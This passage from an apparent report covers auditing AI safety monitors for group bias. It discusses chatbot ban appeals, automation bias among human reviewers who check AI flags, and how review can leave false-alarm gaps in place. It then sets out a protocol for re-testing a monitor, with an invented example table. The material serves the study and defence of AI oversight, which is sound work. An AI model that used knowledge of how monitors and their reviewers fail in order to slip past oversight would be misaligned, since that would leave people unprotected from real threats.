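For chatbots, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts and 52,000 appeals for the second half of 2025. About 3% of the appeals (1,700) succeeded. The company gives no breakdown by group, so we can't tell whether appeals reduce or increase any bias in the bans.

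Experiments suggest that reviewers do not always judge independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a more favorable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), apparently a report of the same experiment, adds that people who were skeptical of AI were more accurate overall but also changed more labels that were already right. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal content with help from an AI. When the AI's suggestion was too broad, they often asked for too much to be removed, even with a design meant to help them evaluate the suggestion.

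The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that this focus may encourage developers to design systems whose reviewers overrule the AI too often. Reviewers of a threat monitor could then dismiss real threats.

Review can also reduce false alarms without making them fairer. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of group A's harmless messages and 10% of group B's, and reviewers uphold 40% of these flags in both groups. The final error rates are 2% and 4%, so group B's harmless messages are still twice as likely to be wrongly flagged after review. If reviewers share the monitor's bias and uphold 60% of group B's false alarms but still 40% of group A's, the rates are 2% and 6%.

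A company could measure how much a monitor's flag influences reviewers by showing some of them a conversation with the flag and others the same conversation without it. If reviewers who see the flag uphold many more false alarms, they are partly repeating the monitor's judgment.

Reviewers who receive only flagged messages can't correct misses. Sending them the cases the monitor is unsure about doesn't solve this problem. Wang and Song found that 84% of MiniMax's errors came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, and that the models were about equally confident in their errors whichever group the sentence was about. Reviewers would also need a random sample of unflagged messages, although reading these would reduce privacy.

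### Testing the monitor again

After trying a remedy, a developer should repeat the audit on prompts that played no part in designing it:

1. Write matched harmless and harmful prompts. Each should have a version without a cue, one with an irrelevant personal detail and one for each group. Speakers of a dialect should write or check its versions. Include borderline cases, and threats in which the target's identity matters.
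2. Run the old and new monitors on the same prompts, with the same settings. Unless the remedy is a new instruction, keep the wording the same too. In Laubrock's study, just changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by an average of 0.78, about twice the difference between groups A and B.
3. Report the hit rate and false alarm rate for each group, then d′ and c with their margins of error. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that raw refusal rates can mislead when one group's prompts are more often toxic than another's.
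4. Use McNemar's test to compare the old and new verdicts within each group. If the remedy removes false alarms on 6% of harmless prompts and creates them on 1%, about 220 harmless prompts per group give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
5. If the remedy involved retraining, repeat it with several random seeds and report the worst run as well as the average.

The last table shows why the developer needs all four rates. It uses groups A and B from earlier, with invented results for the retrained monitor.

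| | Group A hits | Group A false alarms | Group B hits | Group B false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Higher cut-off for group B | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Lower cut-off for group A | 95% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Retraining that improves sensitivity | 96% | 4% | 96% | 4% |

All three remedies eliminate the gap in false alarms between the groups. But raising the cut-off for group B doubles the number of threats missed in that group, and lowering it for group A doubles that group's false alarms without reducing group B's. Only retraining the monitor reduces both false alarms and missed threats in both groups.
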